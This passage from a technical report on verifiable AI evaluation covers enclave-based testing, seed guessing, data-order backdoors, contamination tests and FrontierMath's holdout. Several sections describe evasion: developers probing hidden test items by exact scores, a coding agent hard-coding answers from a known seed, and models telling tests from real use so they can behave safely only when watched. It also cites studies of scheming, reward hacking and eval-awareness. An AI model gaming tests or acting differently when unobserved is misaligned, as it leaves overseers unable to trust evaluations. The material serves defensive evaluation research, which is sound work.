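2. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of the software it is running. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip, so nobody else can forge it.
3. Each side checks the hash against the software it expects, then uploads its private material through an encrypted connection. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends the prompts and the scoring code.
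4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of it, but software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The pilot did not meet all these conditions. Gemini depends on proprietary code that the team could not replace in time. Nobody outside Google could fully inspect that code, and the automatic check did not cover all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running.

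Trask and colleagues say an enclave is secure if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the pilot, Google was the cloud provider, owned the model and wrote the code, which nobody else could fully inspect. The pilot therefore protects well against accidental logging of prompts, which may be the more common problem, but much less well against a company that set out to copy them. Running the test on another company's cloud, with code the evaluator could inspect, would be more convincing.

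Trask and colleagues spent most of their effort on legal agreements and code review. Computation is a smaller obstacle, with an overhead they put below 5%. Larger models would also need enclaves that span many machines, which the team has not yet tried.

### What a score reveals from inside an enclave

An enclave hides the prompts and answers but still releases the score, so a developer who receives exact scores can use the majority-vote attack on a test they have never seen.

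They can also find out whether a particular question is in the test by submitting two versions of a model that differ only in their answer to that question. If the exact scores differ, the question is in the test, and the version with the higher score has the right answer. By changing the answers to many candidate questions at once, they could check a long list with far fewer submissions.

The defences against adaptivity are therefore still necessary. The evaluator has to approve every run, so they can count the runs and enforce a budget. The enclave could also run the Ladder or Thresholdout and release only the filtered result, and both sides could read the code for this beforehand. Sending the score only to the evaluator protects the test until the evaluator publishes the score, since the developer can read a public leaderboard.

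## Random numbers inside the training run

Training a model uses far more random numbers than drawing a test set. These numbers usually come from the same library as those used for the held-out split, and often from the same seed, so careless seeding can spoil the split. Anyone who controls the random numbers used in training can also influence the model.

### Where training uses randomness

A typical run begins by splitting the data at random into training and test items. The program then sets the model's weights to small random numbers, because neurons that started identical would all learn the same thing. It shuffles the training items and feeds them to the model in small batches. If the items are pictures, it may also augment them by cropping, flipping or recolouring them at random. Many models use dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each step so that the model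 can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Some developers also add noise to the model's updates for differential privacy, the property behind Thresholdout, so that the finished model reveals very little about any one person's data.

Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, examined how 13 machine learning libraries produce these numbers. The table shows the defaults in the best-known ones:

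| Library | Default generator | Default seed |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors, Philox on GPUs | Operating system, or the clock on 32-bit Windows |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None: the user must supply one |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system |
| scikit-learn | NumPy's | NumPy's |
| Keras | That of the library it runs on | The fixed string "global_seed" |

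None of these generators is cryptographic. Philox works like a cipher, but according to Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson's *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023), its designers deliberately weakened it for speed. If Prabhu and colleagues have read Keras's code correctly, everyone who keeps its defaults uses the same seed. The version of Keras that comes with TensorFlow picks a seed between 1 and a billion, and a program that tests 100,000 seeds a second could try them all in under three hours.

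Only two of the 13 libraries offer a cryptographic generator, and both are for differential privacy, where the noise has to be unpredictable. One of them, Opacus, leaves the generator off by default because it is slow. The package that supplies the generator has had no update since 2021 and needs modification to work with current versions of Opacus and PyTorch.

### A seed with 23 bits of uncertainty

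TensorFlow Federated lets many devices train one model without sharing their raw data. A server combines the devices' updates and can add privacy noise before sending the result back. Prabhu and colleagues found that the seed for this noise comes from the server's clock and goes up by a fixed amount each round.

A participant who knows when the server started to within ten seconds has only ten million possible seeds to try, or about 2²³, one for each microsecond. They could generate the noise for each seed and compare it with the update they received. Subtracting the right noise would leave an almost clean update, which may be enough to reconstruct some of the private training data. DeltaSiege, an auditing tool that looks for violations of differential privacy, would probably not catch this. When the researchers ran it on Opacus, it reported about as many violations with a cryptographic generator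 as without one.

A script that seeds a test draw from the clock has the same problem. If an evaluator drew 100 prompts from 1,000 this way, a developer who knew the time of the draw to within ten seconds and the first three prompts in order could usually find the seed in less than two minutes and work out the other 97.

### Sharing a seed between the split and the training

Many training scripts set one seed at the top and use it for everything. Training code that has the seed, or can guess it, can then rerun the split and find out which items are in the test, so the generator's guarantee about test scores no longer applies.

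A shared seed can also distort a test when nobody is cheating. Suppose a program writes 1,000 arithmetic problems and sets each one's difficulty to a random number between 0 and 1, starting from seed 42. A second program restarts the same generator with seed 42, takes one number per problem, and holds out every problem whose number is below 0.1. Even if the generator is cryptographic, the two programs get identical numbers, so the test consists of the hundred or so easiest problems.

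### RNGGuard

Prabhu and colleagues built a tool called RNGGuard to fix the defaults without waiting for each library's maintainers. It searches a library's source code for every function that depends on random numbers, then replaces the unsafe calls when the training program runs. In its static mode, it supplies a seed from the operating system wherever the programmer has not provided a generator, and uses a cryptographic generator for privacy noise. Its dynamic mode runs statistical tests on the numbers during training.

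The researchers measured the slowdown on a small image classifier. One pass through the data took 15 seconds normally, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. Static mode added 16.5% to the time for training with differential privacy. Testing all the random numbers raised the time from 55 seconds to 571, but running the tests in the background on every tenth sequence brought it down to 108. Preparing batches took most of the time in these runs, so the relative overhead would probably be lower for a large language model, which spends much more time on arithmetic.

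RNGGuard protects a developer from outsiders who might guess a seed, but the developer could still try many seeds and keep the best. An outsider can't distinguish a seed supplied by the operating system from one the developer selected.

### What control of the random numbers allows

In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that someone who controls only the order of the training data can slow learning, undo progress or plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave). Training on small batches works because a random batch pushes the model, on average, in the same direction as the whole dataset. An attacker can choose batches that keep pushing the model in a different direction, even though every example and label is genuine.

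Newer experiments suggest that order alone has a smaller effect. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), the attacker chose only which examples came first. In all four set-ups, accuracy was lower than normal by the fourth pass through the data, but the models kept learning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested the order of harmful examples that an attacker had added to the fine-tuning data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The attack worked best when the harmful examples were spread evenly through training, which is roughly what an honest shuffle does. Someone who can already add data may therefore gain little from controlling its order.

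Dahiya and colleagues attacked a safety measurement instead of the training. Randomised smoothing is a method for certifying that small changes to an image won't alter a classifier's answer. It adds bell-curve noise to the image thousands of times and counts the answers. The certified radius, the size of change that should be harmless, is

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where *σ* is the size of the noise, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the most common answer and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

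One bit in each 64-bit number from NumPy's generator decides whether the noise is positive or negative. In the strongest attack, the researchers changed the generator so that this bit always made the noise positive, and the certificate then covered changes in directions that nobody had tested. Among the images whose predicted class stayed the same, 28% got a certified radius at least 1.5 times too large, and the worst was 81 times too large.

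NIST publishes a set of statistical tests for random number generators, and some of them accept samples as small as 100 bits. The attack lowers the share of ones from 50% to 49.2%. In 100 bits that is a difference of less than one bit, far below the standard deviation of five, so tests run at that size would have missed the attack. In a million bits the difference is about 7,800, or nearly 16 standard deviations. Dahiya and colleagues found that three of the tests caught every version of the attack at a million bits but missed the subtler versions in samples below about 100,000 bits. As late as 2026, Prabhu and colleagues found no library that reported running its generator through such a set of tests.

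Even a long test of a generator's output can't show that the seed was unpredictable, because a good generator seeded with 42 would pass. Outsiders can better check a published split by recomputing it with their own software, and they would notice a doctored generator. Checking the random numbers used in training is harder, because they are mixed into billions of other calculations.

### Verifiable Dropout

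Lee, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Dropout*, made one of these steps checkable. They were concerned about customers who pay a cloud company to train a model. A dishonest company could choose which neurons to switch off, making the model worse at recognising some classes, and then blame bad luck. Their method works as follows:

1. The customer supplies a fresh random number. For each dropout layer, the trainer combines it with the model's name, the training step, the batch and the layer, then hashes the result.
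2. The trainer signs that hash with a secret key. The hash of the signature is the seed.
3. The trainer hashes the seed together with a counter, again and again, to get a stream of 32-bit numbers. Each number decides whether to keep one of the layer's values or set it to zero.
4. A program called a zero-knowledge virtual machine repeats the dropout step on a rounded copy of the layer's values. It produces a receipt, which proves that the calculation was correct without revealing the values.
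5. The customer checks the signature and the seed, then the receipt, and finally that the hashes in the receipt match what the trainer reported.

The checks correctly failed when the researchers replaced the seed, claimed a different dropout rate or altered the layer's values. The main drawback is speed. A proof for a layer of 128 to 2,048 values took several seconds to tens of seconds, while a layer in a large language model can process billions of values in a single training step. Lee and colleagues suggest proving only a random subset of steps.

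The method also has two gaps. First, it uses Ed25519 signatures, each of which depends on a secret number. Honest software always calculates this number in the same way, so it produces only one signature per message, but the customer can't check that. A dishonest trainer could make a thousand valid signatures for the same layer and keep the one that switched off the neurons they wanted off. A scheme with only one valid signature per message, such as BLS, would prevent this. Second, the receipt covers a rounded copy of one layer, so it doesn't prove that the rest of the model used the result.

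### Rerunning the training

An auditor could avoid these proofs by rerunning the training from the logged seeds and comparing the results, but two runs with the same seed can produce different models. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸, which comes to 0 in single precision, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ comes to 10⁻⁶. A GPU splits long sums among many processors and often adds the parts in whatever order they finish, which can vary between runs.

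*Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a test in which varying the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation changed one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

Developers can fix the order of the additions, but this usually slows training. Qiang and colleagues report that a fixed order slows the backward pass of attention, an important step, by up to 37.9%, and that better scheduling makes the fixed-order version up to 1.28 times faster. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured a total slowdown of 13% to 50% when fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, with larger slowdowns for longer texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a much larger model, describes code for fully repeatable training with "minimal performance overhead". The slowdown therefore seems to depend heavily on how much work goes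 into the code.

A training run that repeats exactly on one machine may still differ on an auditor's machine, because even a correct calculation may not match bit for bit on different hardware (*Hawkeye*, 2026). *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models of up to 117 million parameters. The trainer uses higher precision than needed, rounds the intermediate results and shares the rounding decisions with the auditor.

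*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) went further with a language model of 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can rerun any step of its training on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple GPU and get the same bits. One obstacle was that the three types of hardware produce different random numbers from the same seed. The researchers switched to a generator that computes the number at each position directly from the seed and the position, as the pseudorandom functions of Goldreich and colleagues do. The order of the training data depends only on the seed and the list of data files. Getting identical bits on all three types of hardware makes matrix multiplications several times slower.

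Rerunning a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so auditors check random parts of it. In Xia and colleagues' proposed procedure, the trainer commits to a record of every step and regularly saves the complete state of the run, including the state of the random number generator. After the trainer has sealed the records, the next drand value selects the steps to check. The auditor loads the last saved state before each selected step, reruns the training from there and compares every bit. In their experiments, they reran 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same type of hardware and software, and all the steps matched exactly. The prototype used the auditor's own random numbers instead of drand's.

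The formula for finding bad prompts in a pool also applies to training steps. If an auditor selects 10 of 200 steps at random, the chance of selecting a bad one is 5% if there is only one and 41% if there are ten. Rerunning the steps between a saved state and the selected step raises these chances, but one doctored batch would still be easy to miss. Xia and colleagues also tried focusing checks on steps where the trainer's records looked unusual. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but added 38% in a test with skipped updates. Since a cheating trainer would write those records, selecting steps uniformly seems safer.

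Other systems accept small rounding differences. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) rerun short segments of training and check that the result is close enough to the recorded one. They tested this on models of at most 500,000 parameters. Xia and colleagues object that a trainer can hide a gradual change inside any tolerance. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combine a signed record of every step with occasional reruns, which increases training time by at most 19% for a model of 2 billion parameters. But the program that signs the record runs on the trainer's own machines, and the practical version works only if the trainer cannot tamper with it.

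*OVIG* (2026) describes exact reruns as difficult to deploy in optimised training. Even a perfect rerun shows only that the trainer used the logged seed. Unless the seed came from a beacon, the trainer could have run the training with a hundred seeds and logged the one that gave the best result.

### Coding agents and fixed seeds

The model could exploit a known seed if it is an agent that can read the program testing it. Suppose an agent has to write a sorting function, and the test program generates 1,000 random lists from seed 42. The agent could run the generator, store the sorted lists, and write a function that looks up the answers instead of sorting.

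There doesn't seem to be a published first-hand report of an agent doing this with a seed, but agents have had chances to cheat in similar ways. In the *EvilGenie* (2025) benchmark, agents can read some of the test cases and could write the expected answers into their code. To help detect this, the benchmark secretly holds back a random 30% of the cases, up to ten per problem. A test program that generates its own cases can prevent the problem by choosing its seed after the agent submits its code.

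### A seed from outside the pipeline

For a held-out split, the developer must likewise commit to the pool and the splitting program before a beacon value seeds the split. The training program receives only the finished list of training items and a different seed, such as the hash of the beacon value and the word "training". Outsiders can then check both seeds, and the two sets of random numbers can't coincide as they did for the arithmetic problems.

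The splitting program shouldn't rely on a library's default shuffle, because an update or a different processor could produce a different split from the same seed. NoCherry's method avoids this problem.

If the developer must not know which items are held out, somebody else has to keep the data and split it with a verifiable random function.

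## Proving that held-out items stayed out of training

A developer can choose 100 held-out items by a fair draw and then train on all of them. The commitment and the beacon value show how the developer chose the items, but not whether it later trained on them. Even an honest developer may not know whether it did, because someone may have posted a paraphrase or translation of an item online before the developer collected the training data.

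Sometimes part of the answer was public before anyone wrote the question. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve one private research-level problem. The model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

Outsiders can look for traces of the held-out items in the finished model or check the record of the training run, and random choices help with both.

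### Publishing a random half

Suppose an evaluator writes 1,000 pairs of similar questions and commits to all of them. The evaluator uses a beacon value to pick one question from each pair, publishes those questions, and keeps the rest secret. A year later, the evaluator tests a new model on both sets.

In some pairs, the model will get one question right and the other wrong. If nothing in its training depended on which questions the evaluator published, the right answer is equally likely to be on the published side or the secret side. Suppose there are 400 such pairs, and the model got the published question right in 230 of them. In 400 fair coin flips, the probability of 230 or more heads is only 0.16%. This probability is called the p-value, and a small one is good evidence that the model learned from the published questions. Closer matching between the questions in a pair makes the test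 more sensitive, but the p-value is correct even if they match poorly, because the right answer is still equally likely to be on either side.

This test can also detect training on paraphrases. A model that trained on a translation of a published question, or on a forum thread about it, should do better on that question than on its secret partner. The test will miss the leak if the model learned a method from the published question that works equally well on the partner.

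A similar comparison can support a developer's claim to have kept held-out items out of training. If the developer had trained on all 1,000 items in the same way, the model couldn't do systematically better on the 900 training items than on the 100 held-out ones. A significant difference therefore shows that the developer treated the two groups differently. It doesn't show that the held-out items stayed out entirely, because using the training items ten times and the held-out items once would also produce a difference.

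### Ranking the versions that nobody published

An evaluator can get a p-value from a single question by writing *N* + 1 versions of it that differ only in an arbitrary detail, such as a name or a constant. A beacon value picks the version to publish. Later, the evaluator ranks all the versions by the model's loss, which is low for text that the model considers probable. If training had nothing to do with the choice, the published version comes first with probability at most

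1/(*N* + 1).

With 999 unpublished versions, first place therefore has a p-value of 0.001.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the short proof. For any finished model, at most *k* versions can rank in the top *k*. If the evaluator chose the published version at random and independently of the model, the chance that it is one of those is at most *k*/(*N* + 1). The proof assumes nothing about the training data or how models memorise.

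The test also works with any ranking method that does not depend on the evaluator's choice, so it can be used on models that return only text. The evaluator could ask a model without web access which of ten versions of each question it has seen before. If the model picked the published version for 7 of 20 questions, the p-value would be 0.0024.

The evaluator has to commit to the full list before the draw. Otherwise, someone who wanted to accuse a developer could write 999 clumsy alternatives afterwards, and the published version would rank first in almost any model.

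If the detail is a constant in a mathematics problem, it will probably survive translation. Zhang and colleagues prefer a canary, a random string that the owner hides in a web page where only a crawler is likely to read it. Nobody will quote the string elsewhere, so a high rank is evidence that the model trained on that page or a copy of it. But a developer who strips out such strings before training can still train on the questions without leaving this evidence.

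The owner can also watermark the text by using a secret key to sort words into two lists, then favouring words from one list when writing. A model trained on enough of this text learns to favour the same words. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected a watermark when it covered as little as 5% of the training text. A benchmark is a far smaller share of a large model's training data, so watermarks seem better suited to big archives.

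### Why ordinary membership tests fall short

Most tests for leaked items use membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a particular text. A simple version flags the text if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. To find out how often this test would wrongly flag a text, someone would have to train the model many times without that text and count how often the loss still fell below the threshold. Outsiders can't do this for a large commercial model because they don't have the training data and couldn't afford the computing.

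Researchers have tried several substitutes, but Zhang and colleagues argue that none is sound. One substitute compares the text with newer texts that the model can't have trained on. But newer texts mention newer events, so the model may assign the older text a higher probability even if it never trained on it. Using texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date reduces this problem, but then the test works only for texts from that short period, which the developer may not have collected.

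Another substitute is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. The final version is usually better written than the drafts, so it isn't a random choice among them. Publication also changes the rest of the web, because other pages repeat details from the text. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but never on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne".

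That objection is serious in a copyright case, where the author has to show that the developer used the book itself. It matters less for a benchmark, because a model that learned a question from somebody's blog post was still trained on the question. The random-half test is meant to show only that the model learned something from the publication.

*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that membership inference tests often flag close neighbours of training items as training items. A positive result could therefore mean that the model trained on the question, a paraphrase of it, or a different question of the same type.

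### The order of the questions

Existing benchmarks rarely have secret partners or unpublished versions, but many have an arbitrary order. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, use the order as the random choice. If a model has never seen a benchmark's file, it should have no preference for the published order over any other. Their basic test computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file, then shuffles the questions *m* times and recomputes it. If *c* of the shuffled files are more probable than the original, the p-value is

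(*c* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

With 100 shuffles, the test's p-value can't go below about 0.01. A more sensitive version cuts the file into, say, 50 pieces, shuffles each piece separately, and uses a t-test to check whether the original order is more probable under the model than the average shuffle across the pieces.

To try this out, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions. They detected none of the three test sets that appeared once in the training data, which had p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. All seven that appeared ten or more times had p-values below one in ten billion. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

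They then tested four public models of up to 7 billion parameters and found little sign of leaks. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. Across about 30 such tests, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time.

The method needs the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide, and it detects only copies that keep the original order. A developer who shuffles the questions or paraphrases them one at a time will pass the test. The method can also give false alarms if the published order was never random. The researchers suspected this for at least 14 of the 57 files in the benchmark MMLU, and they urge benchmark authors to shuffle their questions and say so publicly. An author who used a beacon value for the shuffle could prove that the questions were shuffled.

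### Checking the record of a training run

These tests can produce evidence of a leak, but a clean result doesn't prove there was none. To prove that, an auditor has to know what the developer trained on.

A developer can prove that held-out items stayed out of training with a proof-of-training-data, a protocol described by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer gives the auditor the data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. A dishonest developer might invent a record that ends in the right weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who trains on a private dataset before starting on the declared one.

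To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the data:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₐ) ∘ *r*).

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the training items, ∘ means joining strings end to end, and *r* is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single letter in the dataset changes both, so the developer can't start from weights already trained on other data or design a false dataset to fit a finished run.

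The seed can also determine a held-out set, which is the last items in the order. But the developer could search four billion values of *r* for a favorable split, so a later beacon value would be a better seed.

The auditor then makes two kinds of check:

1. A model's loss on a text drops most sharply just after it trains on that text. The auditor takes 1% of the text from each segment of the run and checks that the drop comes at the right checkpoint. This costs about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself.
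2. The auditor retrains a few segments, which can be random or suspicious-looking ones, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. Small differences are acceptable because of rounding on different hardware.

The main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, and the largest model had a billion. The checks exposed runs that the researchers had spliced together from two others, and checkpoints made by averaging instead of training. The loss check generally can't detect extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to try. But an auditor who knows the held-out items could look for a sudden drop in loss on them at every checkpoint.

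Retraining revealed extra data, but only in large amounts. The smallest addition in these experiments was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens (words or parts of words). Ten copies of a test with 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each total only a million tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data, so nobody can commit to the data beforehand.

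Exact reruns would catch any change in the steps that the auditor selects, and Xia and colleagues have tested them on models of up to 14 billion parameters. But those ten copies would fit into three of the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' main run, so an auditor who reran a random 1% of the steps would have about a 3% chance of selecting at least one of those three.

A zero-knowledge proof could cover every step without showing the auditor any data. The developer would publish hashes of the dataset and the finished weights, and prove that running the agreed program on that dataset produces those weights. In 2023, Choi and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs of a whole training run impractically slow. Lee and colleagues' proofs for dropout, a single small operation, are also slow, which suggests that little had changed by 2025.

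### The run that nobody declared

Even a perfect proof of training would only connect one dataset to one set of weights. The developer could still serve different weights during the evaluation. An enclave that checks the hash of the weights before the test would prevent this.

The declared dataset could also contain the held-out items in altered form. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, and searching for long runs of shared words misses a good paraphrase. For example, the developer could secretly train a second model on the held-out items, use it to write a million practice problems, and add those to the declared data. Every step of the declared run would then be correct, and no held-out item would appear in the dataset word for word.

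To rule this out, the auditor would need to know where all the data came from and have a proof of training for every model that wrote some of it. Otherwise they would have to account for everything the developer's computers did, which is much harder than checking one run. A random-half test helps because it doesn't depend on what the developer declares. If the second model's practice problems helped more with the published questions than with their secret partners, the scores could show it.

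### FrontierMath's holdout

Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark has a holdout, but much still depends on trust. In the version that Epoch AI used until June 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in the three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest, with their solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20.

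The holdout is therefore much stronger in Tier 4 than in the easier tiers, where OpenAI lacked only the solutions to 53 problems and could have paid mathematicians to solve them. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer complained about this arrangement and called the messaging about the holdout "muddled".

FrontierMath's holdout set doesn't seem to have been drawn at random from a finished pool of problems. In January 2025, two months after announcing the benchmark, Epoch AI was still finalising a 50-problem holdout set. A comment in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes Epoch AI's lead mathematician: "we're currently developing a hold-out dataset". For Tier 4, Epoch AI's score reports give the sizes of the held-out part and the rest but don't mention random selection.

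A mathematician who contributed problems wrote in the same thread that OpenAI's verbal promise not to train on them wouldn't be very reassuring even in writing, because it was unclear how anyone would check it. Other commenters pointed out that OpenAI could keep the promise and still use its scores on the problems to guide development. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch AI was not involved in OpenAI's own early tests of its o3 model.

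The best available evidence is a comparison of scores on the two parts. These are the Tier 4 results for three OpenAI models, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and the report on GPT-5.4:

| Model | Solved, of 28 that OpenAI could see | Solved, of 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 | 11 |

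Epoch AI correctly found "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, but those results are weak evidence that there was no overfitting. The model did better on the 20 held-out problems than on the problems OpenAI had seen. If the held-out problems had been drawn at random, only about 2% of draws would have favoured them this strongly. This may have been luck, or the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a real advantage on the problems OpenAI had seen.

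In the easier tiers the gap was reversed, with GPT-5.4 Pro solving 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. Epoch AI notes that this difference is not statistically significant. Its standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so a test at the usual 5% level would detect a true ten-point advantage less than 40% of the time.

If Epoch AI had given OpenAI a random half of the 290 problems and kept the other half, the split would have removed the doubt about difficulty, but the difference between a model's scores on the two halves would still have had a standard error of 5.9 points. With a few hundred problems, this comparison can detect only a large leak.

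OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the revised benchmark, according to Epoch AI. For a newer collection of unsolved problems, described on the Open Problems page of *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI sells access to the programs that check solutions and commits to offering it uniformly, with no exclusive deals. A model can't have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody has solved, but this protection ends once someone publishes a solution. Epoch AI lists solutions found elsewhere for its set of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because later models may have trained on them.

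## When the model or its owner can tell a test from ordinary use

A pseudorandom draw hides which prompts an evaluator will choose, but not that they are a test. If every prompt in the pool looks like an exam question, so will every prompt drawn from it. A model could then behave well on all of them and differently with real users. Its owner could get the same effect more directly by sending the evaluator's prompts to a safer model.

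### What would have to be indistinguishable

The definition of pseudorandomness applies here if test inputs replace the generator's output and ordinary inputs replace the coin flips. If a procedure *D* outputs 1 for "test" and 0 for "ordinary use", its advantage is the difference between its probability of outputting 1 on test inputs and on ordinary inputs.

Suppose that no procedure costing about as much as running the model has an advantage above *ε*. The rate of harmful answers then differs by at most *ε* between tests and ordinary use, because "run the model and answer 1 if its reply is harmful" is one of those procedures. (Total variation distance gives the same bound for generated prompts, without any limit on computing power.)

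No better bound is possible. If some *D* has an advantage of *a*, a developer could build a model that replies safely when *D* outputs "test" and harmfully otherwise. The model's rate of harmful replies would be higher by *a* in ordinary use than in tests.

Cryptographers can base a generator's security on a problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. Nobody has an equivalent basis for claiming that test prompts can't be distinguished from ordinary ones, so evaluators have to measure how well the best available detectors distinguish them, and someone may always build a better detector. Files, tool responses, the date and anything else the model receives could also reveal the test.

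### How well models recognise tests

In 2025, Joe Needham and four colleagues asked nine frontier models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from an evaluation. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

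*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 newer models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of ordinary use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than all of these and may well do better.

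AUROC is not an advantage, but it implies one. If a score has an AUROC of *A*, some cut-off on that score has an advantage of at least

1 − √(2(1 − *A*)).

An AUROC of 0.76 implies a gap of at least 0.31 between a detector's true and false positive rates at its best threshold, and an AUROC of 0.89 implies a gap of at least 0.53. On these transcripts, a model that used the best detector to decide when to reply harmfully could therefore do so at a rate at least 53 percentage points higher outside tests than in them.

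Some of the detectors' success may come from the replies in the transcripts, which a model wouldn't have when deciding how to behave, because it has to judge the prompt before writing anything. All the judges found ordinary conversations less test-like when a Claude model had written the replies than when a GPT or Gemini model had. On the other hand, Li and colleagues assume that models answer the questions honestly, which nobody has tested.

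### Suspecting a test, saying so and acting on it

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and even if it does, its behaviour may not change.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Its researchers tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, gives that figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

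The 96% is hard to interpret without the matching figure for ordinary use. If the possibility also came up in 96% of ordinary conversations, the model's advantage would be zero.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made that comparison for an older model, GPT-5.2, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had GPT-5.2 produce the replies, then asked separate copies of it whether each conversation was a test. Other monitors read the reasoning behind the replies. The scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its instructions, and the reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a good score.

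| Conversations | GPT-5.2 labels them tests when asked | Its reasoning mentions an alignment test | Its reasoning discusses oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (bug fixing) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 can recognise practically all reward-hacking tests, but counting only its explicit suspicions would suggest that it seldom does. The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real use came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

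In the worst case, a model could use this detector to decide when to misbehave, and do so in about 95% of real conversations and almost never in a scheming test. The table is not evidence that GPT-5.2 does this.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The direction of the effect can be unexpected. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents that run into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real situations, so the tests made them look worse than they were.

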